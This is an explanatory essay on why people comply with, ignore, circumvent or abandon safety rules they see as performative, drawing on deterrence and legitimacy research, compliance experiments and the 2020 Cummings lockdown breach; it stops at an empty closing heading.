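# When safety restrictions are seen as performative: do people comply or route around them?

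## What makes a rule performative, and why people follow rules

A safety restriction is a rule that limits what people may do to prevent harm, such as an age limit on a website, a lockdown during an epidemic, a ban on a drug, or a list of requests that a chatbot declines. No authority can watch everyone, so these rules depend on people choosing to follow them even when they could break them. People's willingness to do so may change once they decide that a rule is for show. Some comply anyway, some stop paying attention, some look for a way around the rule, and some take their business elsewhere. Criminologists, psychologists, economists and legal philosophers have all studied why, mostly using different terms.

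Some websites ask users to tick a box beside the words "I am over 18" but require no proof, so a child of thirteen can tick it in a second. The section of the Online Safety Act 2023 headed *“Age verification” and “age estimation”* (2024) excludes from both terms any measure that only requires users to declare their own age. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* lists self-declaration among the methods the regulator does not consider capable of being highly effective. Most children who have met a tick box think it does not work, according to BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government. A child who meets one therefore has good grounds to suspect that it is there for somebody else's benefit.

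### Three flaws

A performative restriction is a rule that people believe exists for show rather than to prevent the harm it names. They can be wrong in either direction. Drivers slow down for an empty camera housing if they think it holds a working camera, and a shoplifter may ignore a warning sign that has a real camera behind it. But people seldom believe a rule is for show without reason, and usually the rule has at least one of three flaws.

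An unenforced rule is one that an authority announces but rarely or never applies. A typical example is a "No ball games" sign on a housing estate lawn where children have played football for years without anyone stopping them.

An ineffective rule is enforced every time, but most people can easily get around it. For example, a supermarket may enforce a limit of two bags of flour per customer at every till, but a shopper who wants four can join the queue again.

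A rule is hypocritical if its makers break it, or exempt themselves or people they favour. An example is a manager who bans phones in meetings and then takes a call during one. A rule is also hypocritical if its makers do not act on the reason they give for it, as when a hotel asks guests to reuse towels to protect the environment but leaves the lights on all night in its empty conference rooms.

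The tick box is plainly ineffective. It is also unenforced if the company never removes the children who got in. A child who thinks the company wants young users and added the box to protect itself in court will also see hypocrisy. People who complain that a rule is "just for show" rarely say which flaw they mean, but the right repair depends on the flaw, since more inspectors will not help a rule that its own makers break.

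### Four responses

Complying means following the rule, as when a child closes a page marked "over-18s only". Ignoring means breaking the rule without any special step, because nothing stands in the way, as when the child scrolls past the notice. Routing around, or circumvention, means taking a deliberate step to defeat a restriction while still using the service or substance. Falsely ticking a box to confirm being over 18 is about the smallest such step. Leaving means moving to another service, product or model that lacks the restriction.

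The last three are better counted separately, though researchers and journalists often add them together and call the total evasion. BMG Research reported two of them separately, finding that 39% of British children aged 11 to 17 had got round an age check at least once and 37% had picked a website, app or game because it had no check. Adding these figures could count some children twice. Reducing one behaviour can also increase the other. If a site replaced its tick box with a demand for an identity document, circumvention on that site would fall and its records would show an improvement. But if the children had moved to a site with no check, their exposure to the harm would not have fallen and might have risen.

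If people ignore a rule, someone needs to apply it. If they route around it, they need a stronger barrier or a better reason to respect it. If they leave for a competing service, the services need similar rules. Most compliance figures also make a rule look more persuasive than it was, because they count a child who never wanted to see the site as obedient.

### Four accounts of compliance

**Deterrence** is compliance that comes from the likelihood and size of a penalty. The economist Gary Becker gave the idea its modern form in 1968. *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation* (Engel, 2021) summarises Becker's view that the absence of crime is what needs explaining, because anyone who stands to gain will offend unless a probable and severe enough sanction deters them. People respond to the risk they perceive, which is often far from the real one. *Perceptual Deterrence*, by the Yale social psychologist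 Tom Tyler (2024), ranks certainty of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by speed and then severity.

On this account, an unenforced rule stops working when people find out that nobody enforces it, which may be long after enforcement stopped. For the same reason, a display of enforcement can work for a while. Tyler cites a publicised crackdown on drunken driving, after which offences fell but then returned to their old level as the public realised that the risk of being caught was still low. Hypocrisy should make no difference to someone who only weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the likely penalty, so long as the penalties stay the same for everyone but the hypocrites.

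Few people seem to decide whether to obey a law only by weighing the gain from breaking it against the expected penalty. Waubert de Puiseau, Glöckner and Towfigh (2019), in *Integrating theories of law obedience*, asked Germans how likely they were to commit petty offences such as riding a train without a ticket. Deterrence theory, applied to the fines and risks of detection that participants expected, implied that they would break the law in 94% of the cases with a sure financial gain, but participants rated their own likelihood of doing so much lower.

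Tyler attributes much of that gap to **legitimacy**, the belief that an authority is entitled to set a rule and that people ought to obey it. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) argues that this belief does more to secure obedience than fear of punishment does. In Tyler's theory, legitimacy comes mainly from procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes and applies its rules. People care less about whether a decision goes their way than about having a chance to state their case, consistent and unbiased decisions, an explanation, courtesy, and signs that the authority cares about their needs.

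Most people might therefore still follow a respected authority's unenforced rule, because their sense of duty is partly separate from the risk of punishment. Hypocrisy is far more dangerous than a lack of enforcement, because an authority that exempts itself from its own rule is neither neutral nor trustworthy. An ineffective rule may also do some damage, because a check that any child can defeat makes the authority seem less competent. *Perceived legitimacy of authority influences rule endorsement and intent to comply* (Radkani, Qian and Saxe, 2025) defines a legitimate authority as impartial, competent and benevolent, and reports that people were more willing to endorse and follow the same rule when such an authority set it.

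Legitimacy correlates with compliance, but the evidence that it causes compliance is weaker. Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues recount that in Tyler's original study of 1,575 Chicago residents, the correlation was 0.22, and the effect shrank by 70% after adjustment for the risk of punishment and other factors. People who would obey the law anyway may think better of the police. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) accept that fair treatment has value in itself but doubt that researchers have shown it to reduce crime. In a survey experiment with 2,003 American adults, reported in *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025), the way an imagined officer treated a driver was related to how legitimate people thought the police were, but not to whether they would comply. Legitimacy may still matter, and a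 single polite encounter may do little to change it.

Many people practise **conditional rule-following**, keeping a rule if enough others keep it. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, distinguish people who follow a rule whatever others do, people who break it whatever others do, and people who switch from breaking to following once a large enough share of others comply or disapprove of breaches. Engel suggests that a breach might spread, even when it changes nobody's chance of a penalty, because it offers an excuse and makes the rule look as if it is eroding or was only ever a recommendation.

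If many people follow a rule only while enough others seem to, an unenforced rule can last for years when people break it in private, but can collapse quickly once they see each other breaking it. One open breach leads the person who needs the most others to comply to break the rule too, and that breach leads the next person to do the same. How far this spreads depends on how these thresholds vary across the group and on how many people would keep the rule regardless.

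**Reactance** is the urge to do something because one has been told not to. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. Rosenberg and Siegel's *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* describes a motivational state that arises when something threatens or removes a person's freedom to act, and that drives the person to restore it. The theory fits performative rules less well than the other three do. A sign that nobody enforces takes away little freedom, so it should provoke little reactance. A strict rule that its makers break should provoke more, because the people under it can see others enjoying the freedom they have lost. Reactance also implies that some people will break a rule even when they lose more than they gain, which deterrence cannot explain. Gächter and colleagues found a small group who broke a rule even when punishment was nearly certain, "maybe defiantly"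 in their words.

### An illustrative model

A simple inequality shows how these accounts fit together. The numbers are invented, and no study has measured them. Suppose that a person breaks a rule if

b − c − pf > L

where b is the benefit of breaking it, c the effort of getting round it, p the perceived chance of a penalty, f the size of the penalty, and L the obligation the person feels to obey. Everything is in the same imaginary units.

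| Situation | b | c | pf | b − c − pf | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 6 | 7 | Complies |
| Enforcement stops | 10 | 2 | 0 × 40 = 0 | 8 | 7 | Breaks the rule |
| Hypocrisy lowers obligation | 10 | 2 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 6 | 5 | Breaks the rule |
| Barrier becomes trivial | 10 | 0 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 8 | 7 | Breaks the rule |

The three failures look the same from outside but need different repairs. Where enforcement has stopped, the authority can get this person to comply again with a perceived 2.5% chance of a penalty, half of what it used to maintain. After the hypocrisy, the chance has to rise by half, from the old 5% to 7.5%. That increase would restore the earlier behaviour but not the lost respect, and it may even reduce respect further. Tyler describes research in which penalties crowd out the sense of duty, so that people come to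 treat a fine as a price. If the extra policing cut L from 5 to 4, the necessary chance would rise to 10%. But crowding out is not inevitable. Tyler also cites a trial in which police saturated high-crime areas after training in fair treatment, and crime fell while the legitimacy of the police rose.

The same terms cover the other two accounts. For a conditional follower, L falls as more people visibly break the rule. Reactance increases b. If the ban itself makes the forbidden thing worth 12 instead of 10, the left side of the starting case becomes 8 and the person breaks the rule.

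Leaving the service requires a separate calculation. Suppose a rival service without the rule offers the same benefit of 10, and the effort of switching subtracts 3. Switching is then worth 7. L is not part of this calculation because switching doesn't break the rule, so someone who would never lie to a website may still leave it.

The additive form has some support. Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues found that legitimacy and the deterrence factors contributed separately to people's stated willingness to break the law, with no stable interaction between them. Other evidence conflicts with the model. Their participants were less willing to offend when the gain was larger, the opposite of what b implies, perhaps because people can cheat a little and still think well of themselves. The product pf also implies that a 5% chance of losing 40 deters as much as a 40% chance of losing 5, although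 certainty deters more than severity. Tyler reports an estimate that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. If that is right, the 5% risk in the starting case did not deter the person, who was going to break the rule all along.

A deeper objection is that people who accept a rule may not weigh the reasons for and against following it at all. *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that a legitimate rule supplies an "exclusionary reason", one that removes other considerations from the decision instead of competing with them. In the paper's online experiment, people who had received a rule stopped looking for information that people without one thought worth having. On this view, L mainly determines whether people weigh their options, rather than being one factor they weigh. Discovering that a rule is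 a sham would then do more than lower L slightly. It would lead people to start weighing their options, and the weakness of the barrier and the rarity of penalties would matter to them for the first time.

### Evidence that would tell the accounts apart

A fall in compliance after a scandal or a lapse in enforcement is consistent with nearly all of these explanations. To separate deterrence from legitimacy, a researcher would change the chance of a penalty while keeping the rule-maker's conduct the same, and then do the reverse. Real events usually change both. When an official breaks a rule and keeps the job, people see hypocrisy, but they also see that offenders can escape punishment, so compliance could drop because of legitimacy (L) or the perceived chance of a penalty (p). Asking people before and after such an event how likely they think they are to be punished would help distinguish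 the two.

The same official is also one more visible rule-breaker, so people who follow rules only when others do may stop complying for that reason alone. Comparing the official's breach with an equally public one by someone who had no part in making the rule would help separate this from the effect of hypocrisy. If both breaches have the same effect, the official's hypocrisy adds nothing. Signs of reactance would be that people who had little interest in something want it once it is forbidden, and that people respond differently to a blunt order than to the same rule with an explanation.

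In all these cases, the findings depend on whether researchers record behaviour or intentions, and whether they can track people who go elsewhere. A company may be able to tell from its own logs that a user has stopped breaking its rules, but not that the user now does the same thing somewhere else. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because participants have nowhere else to go. Researchers can also hold the penalty fixed while changing who made the rule or how many others are breaking it.

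## Experiments on unfair laws, visible rule-breaking and hypocritical leaders

Laboratory experiments can measure how many people follow a rule that has no purpose, costs them money to follow and carries no penalty for breaking it, which gives a useful baseline. Gächter and colleagues tested such a rule with a simulated traffic light. Participants moved a circle across a screen to a red light and then over a finishing line. They started with $1 and lost five cents every second, so those who finished fastest earned the most. The instructions included a rule to wait for the green light but also explained that participants could move on whenever they liked. The light took 12 seconds to change, and moving early harmed nobody.

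About two-thirds of the 7,732 people who did this task online waited for green. The share was 70% among those who went straight into the task and 58% among those who first had to work out what each choice would earn, so not thinking about the cost explains only part of the obedience. Habits learned at real traffic lights do not explain it, because 60% still waited in a version that replaced the light with a cross above a grey box.

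Most people will therefore follow some rules that have neither a penalty nor a purpose. But nobody had claimed that this traffic light protected anyone. A performative restriction comes with a reason, such as keeping children safe, that people no longer believe. Someone who waits at a pointless light may react differently to a rule that seems dishonest.

Much of the obedience depended on what people expected of one another. Spectators' median guess was that 60% of participants had waited, which was close to the truth, and nine in ten said most people would find jumping the light inappropriate. Another group said whether they would wait at each of five levels of compliance by others. In this group, 28.5% would wait if no more than a fifth of the others did, and 56% would if more than four-fifths did. A fifth would wait at every level, 34% at none, and 31% only once enough others did. The rest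 showed no consistent pattern.

### Seeing other people break the rule

Gächter and colleagues then ran a second round in which most participants saw between one and six other circles replaying the moves of earlier players. Among those who saw no one else, 77% waited at the light. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more cut that figure by about eight points, and when all six companions broke the rule it fell to 55%. Obedient companions raised it only slightly, by an amount that could be chance. People who had watched more violations were still more likely to jump the light in a third round, when they were alone again. In a separate test, watching violations made jumping the light seem less improper but did not change how proper people thought it was to wait.

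Engel got a more reassuring result from 178 people, most of them students. They could earn money by moving up to 48 sliders on a screen, under an arbitrary and unenforced rule that capped the number at 5, 11, 23, 32 or 41. Each person chose first alone and then as one of a group of six, stating what they would do for each possible number of rule-breakers among the other five. Each extra rule-breaker raised the chance of breaking the rule by 2.2 percentage points, so it was 11 points higher with five than with none. Yet even with five, people broke the rule only about as often as they had when choosing alone. The bad examples mainly affected how far people exceeded the cap, with the average choice overshooting it by more when four or five others had broken the rule.

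The two results may differ because of what people believed beforehand. Engel's participants broke the rule 56% of the time when they chose alone, so they may have assumed that others were breaking it too and been surprised to see them obey. Most people in the traffic-light task waited, so they may have been surprised to see someone break the rule. If that is right, publicity about violations does the most damage to rules that people generally keep, and little to rules that everyone already assumes are ignored.

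The effect of seeing others break a rule also depends on the rule. Engel asked 221 people in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada about three everyday rules in situations where they were unlikely to be caught. Seeing one faster car made them about 11 points less willing to keep to a village's 20 mph limit, and seeing many lowered their willingness by another 8 points. Reading that many other investors had hidden their profits from the tax office raised the share who would do the same by 7 or 8 points, though this difference could be due to chance. Rubbish left by earlier hikers in a national park made no difference, since almost nobody said they would leave their own.

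Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, found that people who saw that someone had broken one rule were more likely to break a different one. In one experiment, they hung flyers on bicycles parked beside a wall with a no-graffiti sign in the Dutch city of Groningen. When the wall was clean, 33% of the owners littered with the flyer, and 69% did when it had graffiti on it. In another, they put a fence across the entrance to a car park, with one sign forbidding entry and another forbidding people to lock bicycles to the fence. When bicycles stood unlocked nearby, 27% of people squeezed past the fence, compared with 82% when bicycles were locked to it.

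Those comparisons kept the signs in place and varied the violations. *The Reversal Effect of Prohibition Signs* (2011), by the same researchers, also varied whether a sign was present. It reported that a prohibition sign beside visible violations led to more rule-breaking than the same violations without a sign, apparently because the sign drew attention to how many people were disregarding it. This suggests that an unenforced notice can be worse than no notice. But *Broken Windows, Mediocre Methods, and Substandard Statistics* (Wicherts and Bakker, 2014) questioned the methods and statistics behind this work, and the reversal effect needs independent replication before anyone removes signs because of it.

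### One unjust law and respect for the others

People may also lose respect for a rule because of something unrelated to it. In 1975, the legal historian Lawrence Friedman asked how far disillusionment with one law spreads to the rest. Thirty years later, Nadler found no experiments that had tested this idea and ran three, reported in *Flouting the Law*.

In the first experiment, 98 American undergraduates read six newspaper stories, three of which described laws or proposed laws on the seizure of property, income tax and searches of rented flats. Half the students read versions that stressed the benefits of these laws, and half read versions that made them seem unjust by stressing the threat to civil liberties or the burden on taxpayers. A second experimenter, presenting what looked like an unrelated study, then asked how likely they were to commit eight offences, from drink-driving to taking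 office supplies home. Students who had read the unjust versions rated themselves more likely to offend overall, by 0.41 standard deviations, which is conventionally between a small and a medium effect. Only illegal copying of software showed a clear difference on its own, and the tax question showed none.

In the other two experiments, participants made a decision rather than a prediction. They first read about David Cash, a real 18-year-old who walked away while a friend attacked a seven-year-old girl, whom the friend then murdered. Some read that Cash went to prison for a year, others that he went unpunished. All of them then acted as jurors in the case of a homeless man who had stolen a shopping cart. He had two earlier convictions, so a guilty verdict would send him to prison for life. The evidence was undisputed and the judge's instructions required a conviction, so Nadler counted a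 "not guilty" verdict as disobedience. The table shows how many participants refused to convict.

| Story read beforehand | Female students | Male students | All students | Adults online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash unpunished | 46% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| No story | 42% | 38% | 40% | 24% |
| Cash jailed | 32% | 57% | 41% | 16% |

The story made no overall difference among the students. Women moved in the direction Nadler had predicted, but men unexpectedly moved in the opposite one. The results from a second sample of 149 adults fitted the prediction better and did not differ by sex. But neither the 39% nor the 16% differed reliably from the 24% among people who had read no story, so we cannot tell from the verdicts whether injustice weakened obedience or justice strengthened it. The adults' ratings of the man's guilt give some support to the idea that injustice weakened it. They averaged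 3.4 on a seven-point scale after the unjust outcome, compared with 4.1 after the just one and 4.2 with no story.

Jurors could also have reached these verdicts out of a sense of proportion, without contempt for the law. A life sentence for a shopping cart may seem grotesque to someone who has just read that Cash went free. The first experiment avoids that problem, but it recorded only what students said they might do, minutes after reading the stories. Together, the three experiments make it plausible that one discredited rule lowers respect for others, but they don't show how long the effect lasts.

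### Who made the rule

People may be more or less likely to obey the same rule depending on who set it. Radkani and colleagues reported a preference for legitimate authorities in vignettes about 50 realistic rules, which other people had rated beforehand from very good to very bad. The preference held for both good and bad rules. The researchers were still testing whether legitimacy has an effect that other good qualities in a leader would not have.

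The rule-maker mattered much less when following the rule cost money. *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society* (Suri, Gächter and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, run before and after the 2024 presidential election, that gave 8,340 Americans a task in which coins vanished one by one until the participant pressed a key. The rule was to wait for a signal, which meant losing coins. Compliance was 52.6% among participants told that a supporter of their own party had set the rule and 52.3% among those told that a political opponent had.

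How close people felt to the rule-maker mattered a little more: 55.7% of those who felt close complied, compared with 50.3% of those who felt distant. Suri and colleagues did not assign these feelings at random, so the difference may arise because people who warm to strangers are more obedient. In a similar experiment with 977 Americans, reported in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 64.3% complied when the rule was attributed to ChatGPT and 63.9% when it was attributed to another participant.

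These results need not contradict the vignettes. Radkani and colleagues propose that people use what they know of an authority to work out what a rule is for. People therefore have reason to suspect a public safety rule set by a biased or malevolent official, but not a meaningless rule about coins set by a political opponent. On this reading, a rule-maker's character affects compliance mainly when it changes what people think the rule is for. Character would then be important for safety restrictions, because their stated purpose is often in doubt.

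### Leaders who break their own rules

Hypocrisy gives people a reason to distrust a leader's appeals to ethics. *Psychological Reactance to Leader Moral Hypocrisy* (Rees, Smith and Soderberg, 2024) reports four studies of managers who preach ethics without practising it. In the third, 233 American undergraduates imagined working in a shop. Some read about a manager who treated a customer unethically and then urged the staff to behave well. Others read about an ethical manager, who treated the customer ethically before urging the same, or a neutral one, who did neither. Those who read about the hypocrite scored 1.76 points higher on a seven-point scale of reactance than those who read about the ethical manager, and 0.79 higher than those who read about the neutral one. In the fourth study, of about 290 adults, the gap between the hypocritical and ethical managers was 1.88. Part of that gap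 arose because people saw the hypocrite's appeals to ethics as a use of power over them.

These differences are large, but the scale may measure more than reactance. Three of its seven questions were about pressure, restricted freedom and the wish to decide for oneself. The other four were about how irritating, bothersome, unreasonable or illegitimate the manager's style was, and someone who disapproves of hypocrisy could score highly on those without feeling an urge to rebel.

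The evidence that hypocrisy makes people misbehave is weaker. Rees and colleagues asked the students how likely they were to take some of the shop's used products if the manager would never know. Hypocrisy raised reactance by 1.76 points, and each point of reactance was associated with a 0.36-point rise in the stated likelihood of theft, an indirect effect of 0.63 points (1.76 × 0.36) on a seven-point scale. The researchers assigned the managers at random but did not assign reactance, so students who felt more of it may have differed in other ways that also made them readier to steal.

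Their survey of 192 real pairs of managers and employees fits the theory less well. Employees rated their manager's integrity, while managers rated how much they themselves promoted ethics and how often the employee misbehaved. Going by the published regression coefficients, among managers who said they promoted ethics a lot, the staff of those with low integrity scored only about 0.16 points worse for misconduct, on a seven-point scale, than the staff of those with high integrity. Among managers with low integrity, each extra point of promoting ethics went with about 0.9 points less misconduct. Managers who think well of themselves may also think well of their staff, so this doesn't prove that hypocritical preaching works, but it gives no sign that employees of hypocrites behaved worse overall.

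Hypocrisy can also weaken a rule by making its enforcers reluctant to punish. Police officers and other enforcers sometimes break the rules they apply, and DeAngelo, Makowsky and McCannon (2022), in *Not as I Do*, assume that enforcers dislike punishing others for what they might do themselves. In their laboratory game, each player could gamble at a third party's expense and could also punish others for gambling. The theory predicts that a larger penalty can increase gambling if the penalty and the reward for enforcing it both start out small.

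A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose that half the players who see someone gamble will impose a penalty of 10, so a gambler expects to lose 5. If the penalty doubles to 20 and discomfort about imposing it leaves only a fifth of players willing to do so, a gambler expects to lose only 4. DeAngelo and colleagues found signs of this aversion in how often people gambled and how often they punished, and concluded that tougher penalties for common offences can backfire. In such cases, enforcers leave the rule unenforced to avoid being hypocrites.

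None of these studies compares a hypocritical rule-maker with an equally visible rule-breaker who had no part in making the rule. Rees and colleagues compared bad managers with better ones, and DeAngelo and colleagues gave every player both roles. The traffic-light results show that seeing an ordinary bystander break a rule is enough to reduce compliance, so some of the damage people attribute to a leader's hypocrisy may come from seeing the rule broken.

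### What a penalty adds

Gächter and colleagues tested weak and strong punishment in the traffic-light task. With no penalty, 55% waited. When jumping the light cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited. Adding a 10% chance that anyone who jumped would lose all their earnings left compliance almost unchanged, at 62%. Raising that chance to 90% increased compliance to 78%.

Token enforcement thus achieved almost nothing, which fits the estimate Tyler reports that risks below about 30% barely affect behaviour. It also did no visible harm. Most people who would have waited without the threat still waited under it, and there was no sign that the small penalty made people weigh the risk of punishment instead of treating waiting as a duty.

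The reason an authority gives for a penalty may matter as much as its size. *On Sanction-Goal Justifications* (Mooijman et al., 2017) compared different explanations for identical sanctions across five experiments. When an authority said a sanction was meant to deter rule-breaking, participants felt distrusted and complied less than people who heard no explanation or heard that offenders deserved punishment. This suggests that an authority can make a penalty less effective by implying that it expects people to cheat. Because the experiments varied only the explanation, they don't show that having no sanction would have worked better.

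### Whether legitimacy causes compliance

Most of the evidence that legitimacy leads people to obey comes from surveys. A meta-analysis of this evidence, *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2019), found that people who see authorities as fair and legitimate tend to comply more. Nagin and Telep do not dispute this association, but they object that most of the underlying studies are correlational, and pooling them measures the correlation more precisely without showing what causes it.

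Law-abiding people may simply think better of the police, or people who intend to break rules may judge authorities more harshly as a result. Nadler describes a 1988 telephone survey of American taxpayers in which people who had heard of a friend, neighbour or colleague being overcharged by the tax authority were readier to cheat on their own taxes. Nadler notes that this may not show injustice causing disobedience, because people who already meant to cheat may have been quicker to judge the authority unfair. There is also a gap between how fairly officials behave and how fairly people think they behave, so even a causal link between opinions and compliance would not show that training officers to be fairer works.

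Random assignment deals with these problems but can introduce another. Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2022) point out in *Identifying legitimacy* that whatever changes people's inner motivation to obey an authority usually changes their outside incentives too. For instance, an official who seems fair may also seem competent, and so more likely to catch offenders. Tasks with no penalty, like the traffic light and the coins, avoid this problem because any effect of the rule-maker can't come from fear of punishment.

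The studies of the 50 rules and the hypocritical managers both found that changing an authority's character changes what people think of it and what they say they would do. But when obeying cost real money, changing the rule-maker's political party had almost no effect on compliance. Party is a poor substitute for fairness, though. A proper test would make a rule-maker visibly biased or dishonest and then measure how many people still pay to obey. Until someone does that on a large scale, Nagin and Telep's objection holds for behaviour, even if legitimacy does affect attitudes.

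### What small stakes and stated intentions leave out

Waiting at the red light cost participants about 60 cents, and waiting for the signal in the ChatGPT experiment cost $1.20. Obeying is easier with so little at stake than it would be for a teenager whose friends are all on a forbidden app. With Engel's sliders, fewer people obeyed when the rule cost them more. When everyone else obeyed, 66% of participants kept to the mildest cap, but only 44% kept to the harshest, which cost them almost nine-tenths of what they could earn. The baseline of 55% to 70% is therefore a poor guide to how many people would obey a rule that denies them something they badly want. Laboratory obedience also includes some deference to the researcher, whom participants have little reason to think insincere.

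Stated intentions can understate or overstate how often people break rules. Almost none of Engel's respondents said they would leave rubbish in a national park, while a third of the cyclists in Groningen littered beside a clean wall. People who imagine working for a hypocrite may overstate their defiance, because it has no consequences in a story and they can guess how a self-respecting employee is supposed to react. A vignette also lasts only a few minutes, while a real scandal can run for weeks as people talk it over and watch what their neighbours do.

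Participants in the traffic-light, slider and coins tasks had no barrier to get past and no rival task to switch to, so they could disobey only by ignoring the rule. Their rate of disobedience is therefore weak evidence of how many people would take the trouble to defeat an age check. The tasks also did not measure how many of those who waited at the red light would have gone to another website that offered the same money and had no light.

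## The Cummings lockdown breach in England

People had to give up far more to obey lockdown than to wait at a simulated traffic light. From 23 March 2020, people in Britain had to stay at home, and some missed the funerals of people they loved. Dominic Cummings was chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, whose government imposed these rules. On 27 March, Cummings drove about 260 miles from London to a family property in Durham with his young child and his wife, who had suspected Covid-19. On 12 April, the family made a 60-mile round trip to the town of Barnard Castle.

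*The Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* broke the story on Friday 22 May. In a televised statement on 25 May, Cummings denied breaking the rules and argued that they allowed for exceptional circumstances when someone had a small child to look after. Johnson refused to dismiss him. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core decision-making and political governance* (2025), Cummings resigned in November after his relationship with Johnson broke down.

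The restrictions did not change that weekend, but people learned that someone who had helped make them had apparently broken them. This makes the case close to a natural experiment on hypocrisy, though an imperfect one, because people also learned that he would keep his job and the official account of the rule shifted. Most people had understood it to forbid such journeys, and the government was now defending one as a reasonable judgement.

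### Confidence in the government

The best-known evidence comes from *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020), a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet*. It uses data from University College London's COVID-19 Social Study, which surveyed a panel of adults online every week, and covers 220,755 surveys completed by 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between 24 April and 11 June 2020. Participants rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). People in England rated the UK government, while people in Scotland and Wales rated their devolved governments.

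In England, confidence in the government began to fall on 22 May. It fell most steeply around 25 May, when Cummings made his statement and Google searches for his name peaked, and it had not recovered by mid-June. Confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments showed no similar drop. People also kept their confidence in the health service and in their access to food and medicine, so general pessimism about the pandemic cannot explain the fall in England.

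The easing of lockdown does not explain it well either. Confidence in England fell after Johnson announced on 10 May that the country would begin to reopen, but then steadied and rose slightly in the fortnight before the story broke.

The comparison with Scotland and Wales shows that people did not lose faith in governments generally, but it does not show that the English reacted more strongly than their neighbours. Someone in Cardiff who was furious with Johnson could not show it in these answers, because the question was about the Welsh government. Confidence in Johnson may have fallen just as far in Wales as in England.

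It is also unclear whether the journey or the government's defence of it did the damage. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to non-peer reviewed survey about the Cummings effect*, the sociologist Robert Dingwall suggested that the affair may have been a "last straw" after earlier breaches by public figures. He doubted that the breach by Scotland's chief medical officer, who had to resign, had the same impact, partly because the response was decisive. If he is right, a prompt resignation by Cummings might have prevented much of the loss. The steepest fall coincided with Cummings's refusal to apologise, but by then more people had also heard the story.

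### Reported adherence

Fancourt and colleagues report much less about behaviour. Adherence to the guidelines was already declining gradually before 22 May. Over the next three weeks, the difference between England's decline and that in Scotland and Wales grew. They do not quantify this change in the main text of the letter.

In principle, this comparison comes close to the one missing from the laboratory work on hypocritical leaders. People in Scotland and Wales saw the breach on the same news programmes as people in England, but their own governments set their rules. If seeing anyone break a lockdown is enough to weaken compliance, it should have fallen equally in all three nations. A larger fall in England would suggest that it matters whether the offender belongs to the government that sets your rules.

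England was also reopening sooner than Scotland and Wales. It had replaced the slogan "Stay at home" with "Stay alert", while they kept the original, so the nations had begun to diverge before the scandal. As a hypothetical example, if the gap in adherence had already been widening by 0.02 points a week, it would have been 0.06 points wider after three weeks even without the scandal. The scandal could explain only any widening beyond that.

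The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the UK government for running "Stay alert" advertisements in all four nations, which risked undermining the advice to stay at home outside England. If some people in Scotland and Wales relaxed as a result, the gap between them and people in England would have narrowed, hiding at least part of any effect of the Cummings breach.

Respondents also reported their adherence through a single question, rating from 1 to 7 whether they were following the authorities' recommendations. The same answer could mean different behaviour in different weeks because the recommendations kept changing. Someone who had decided the rules allowed a visit to a grandparent could make the visit and still choose 7.

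The study recruited its panel through mailing lists, the media, charities and targeted appeals rather than by random sampling (Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt, 2021, *Predictors of self-reported adherence to COVID-19 guidelines*). In that paper's sample of 51,600, about 75% were women and 69% had a degree. Weighting brought those shares close to the national figures, but it could not correct for differences in how conscientious people were. People who reported lower compliance also tended to complete fewer surveys, so the panel may have missed some of those who gave up on the rules. These problems cast less doubt on the fall in confidence, which was sudden and specific to one government, than on the slow drift in adherence.

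In the same paper, Wright and colleagues found that people across the panel with more confidence in the government also reported more compliance, but cautious or public-spirited people might score highly on both. They therefore compared each person with their own average between 1 April and 22 June, and tested whether a change in confidence came before a change in compliance. It did, but the association was small, so a sharp loss of trust could have gone with only a slight loss of adherence.

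This fits other research on why people complied. *Why the UK Complied with COVID-19 Law* (Halliday, Finch and Meers, 2022) found that people obeyed the first lockdown mainly out of a sense of what was right. *Undermining loyalty to legality?* (Finch, Halliday and colleagues, 2022) used a national survey from June 2020 and found that people were more likely to keep a lockdown rule if they believed it was law, because they saw the law itself as legitimate. Someone could despise the government and still feel bound by the law or by a duty to their neighbours.

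### What phones recorded

Phone data don't rely on people to report their own behaviour. *Has there been a “Cummings effect” on lockdown compliance?* (Calcea, June 2020) reported that data from Apple phones showed a sharp increase in driving and walking that coincided with the story, but warned that a causal link was hard to prove. People in England had been free to take unlimited exercise since 13 May, so many of the extra walks were legal. The story also broke just before a bank holiday weekend.

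*Compliance with the first UK covid-19 lockdown* found that the share of people who said they were not complying rose steadily from late March to mid-May, along with the temperature, and jumped when Johnson announced the reopening on 10 May. All of this happened before anyone outside Cummings's circle was likely to know about his trip to Durham. Someone who simply compared late May with April would therefore blame Cummings for changes that warm weather and looser rules had already started.

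Visits to other people's homes are a better measure of rule-breaking than walks. Scimex's *High vaccination rates may mean more lockdown rule-breakers* describes a study that tracked such visits in England using phone data from a million anonymous people. Visits fell sharply in the first lockdown and stayed fairly low in the second, which began in November 2020, more than five months after the scandal broke. They rose by as much as 23% during the third lockdown, in February 2021, which the researchers attributed to the vaccine rollout and weariness with restrictions. The study did not test the effect of the scandal, and visits might have been lower without it. But if the affair had destroyed people's willingness to stay out of each other's homes, visits should have been much more common in the second lockdown.

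### Anger and cynicism

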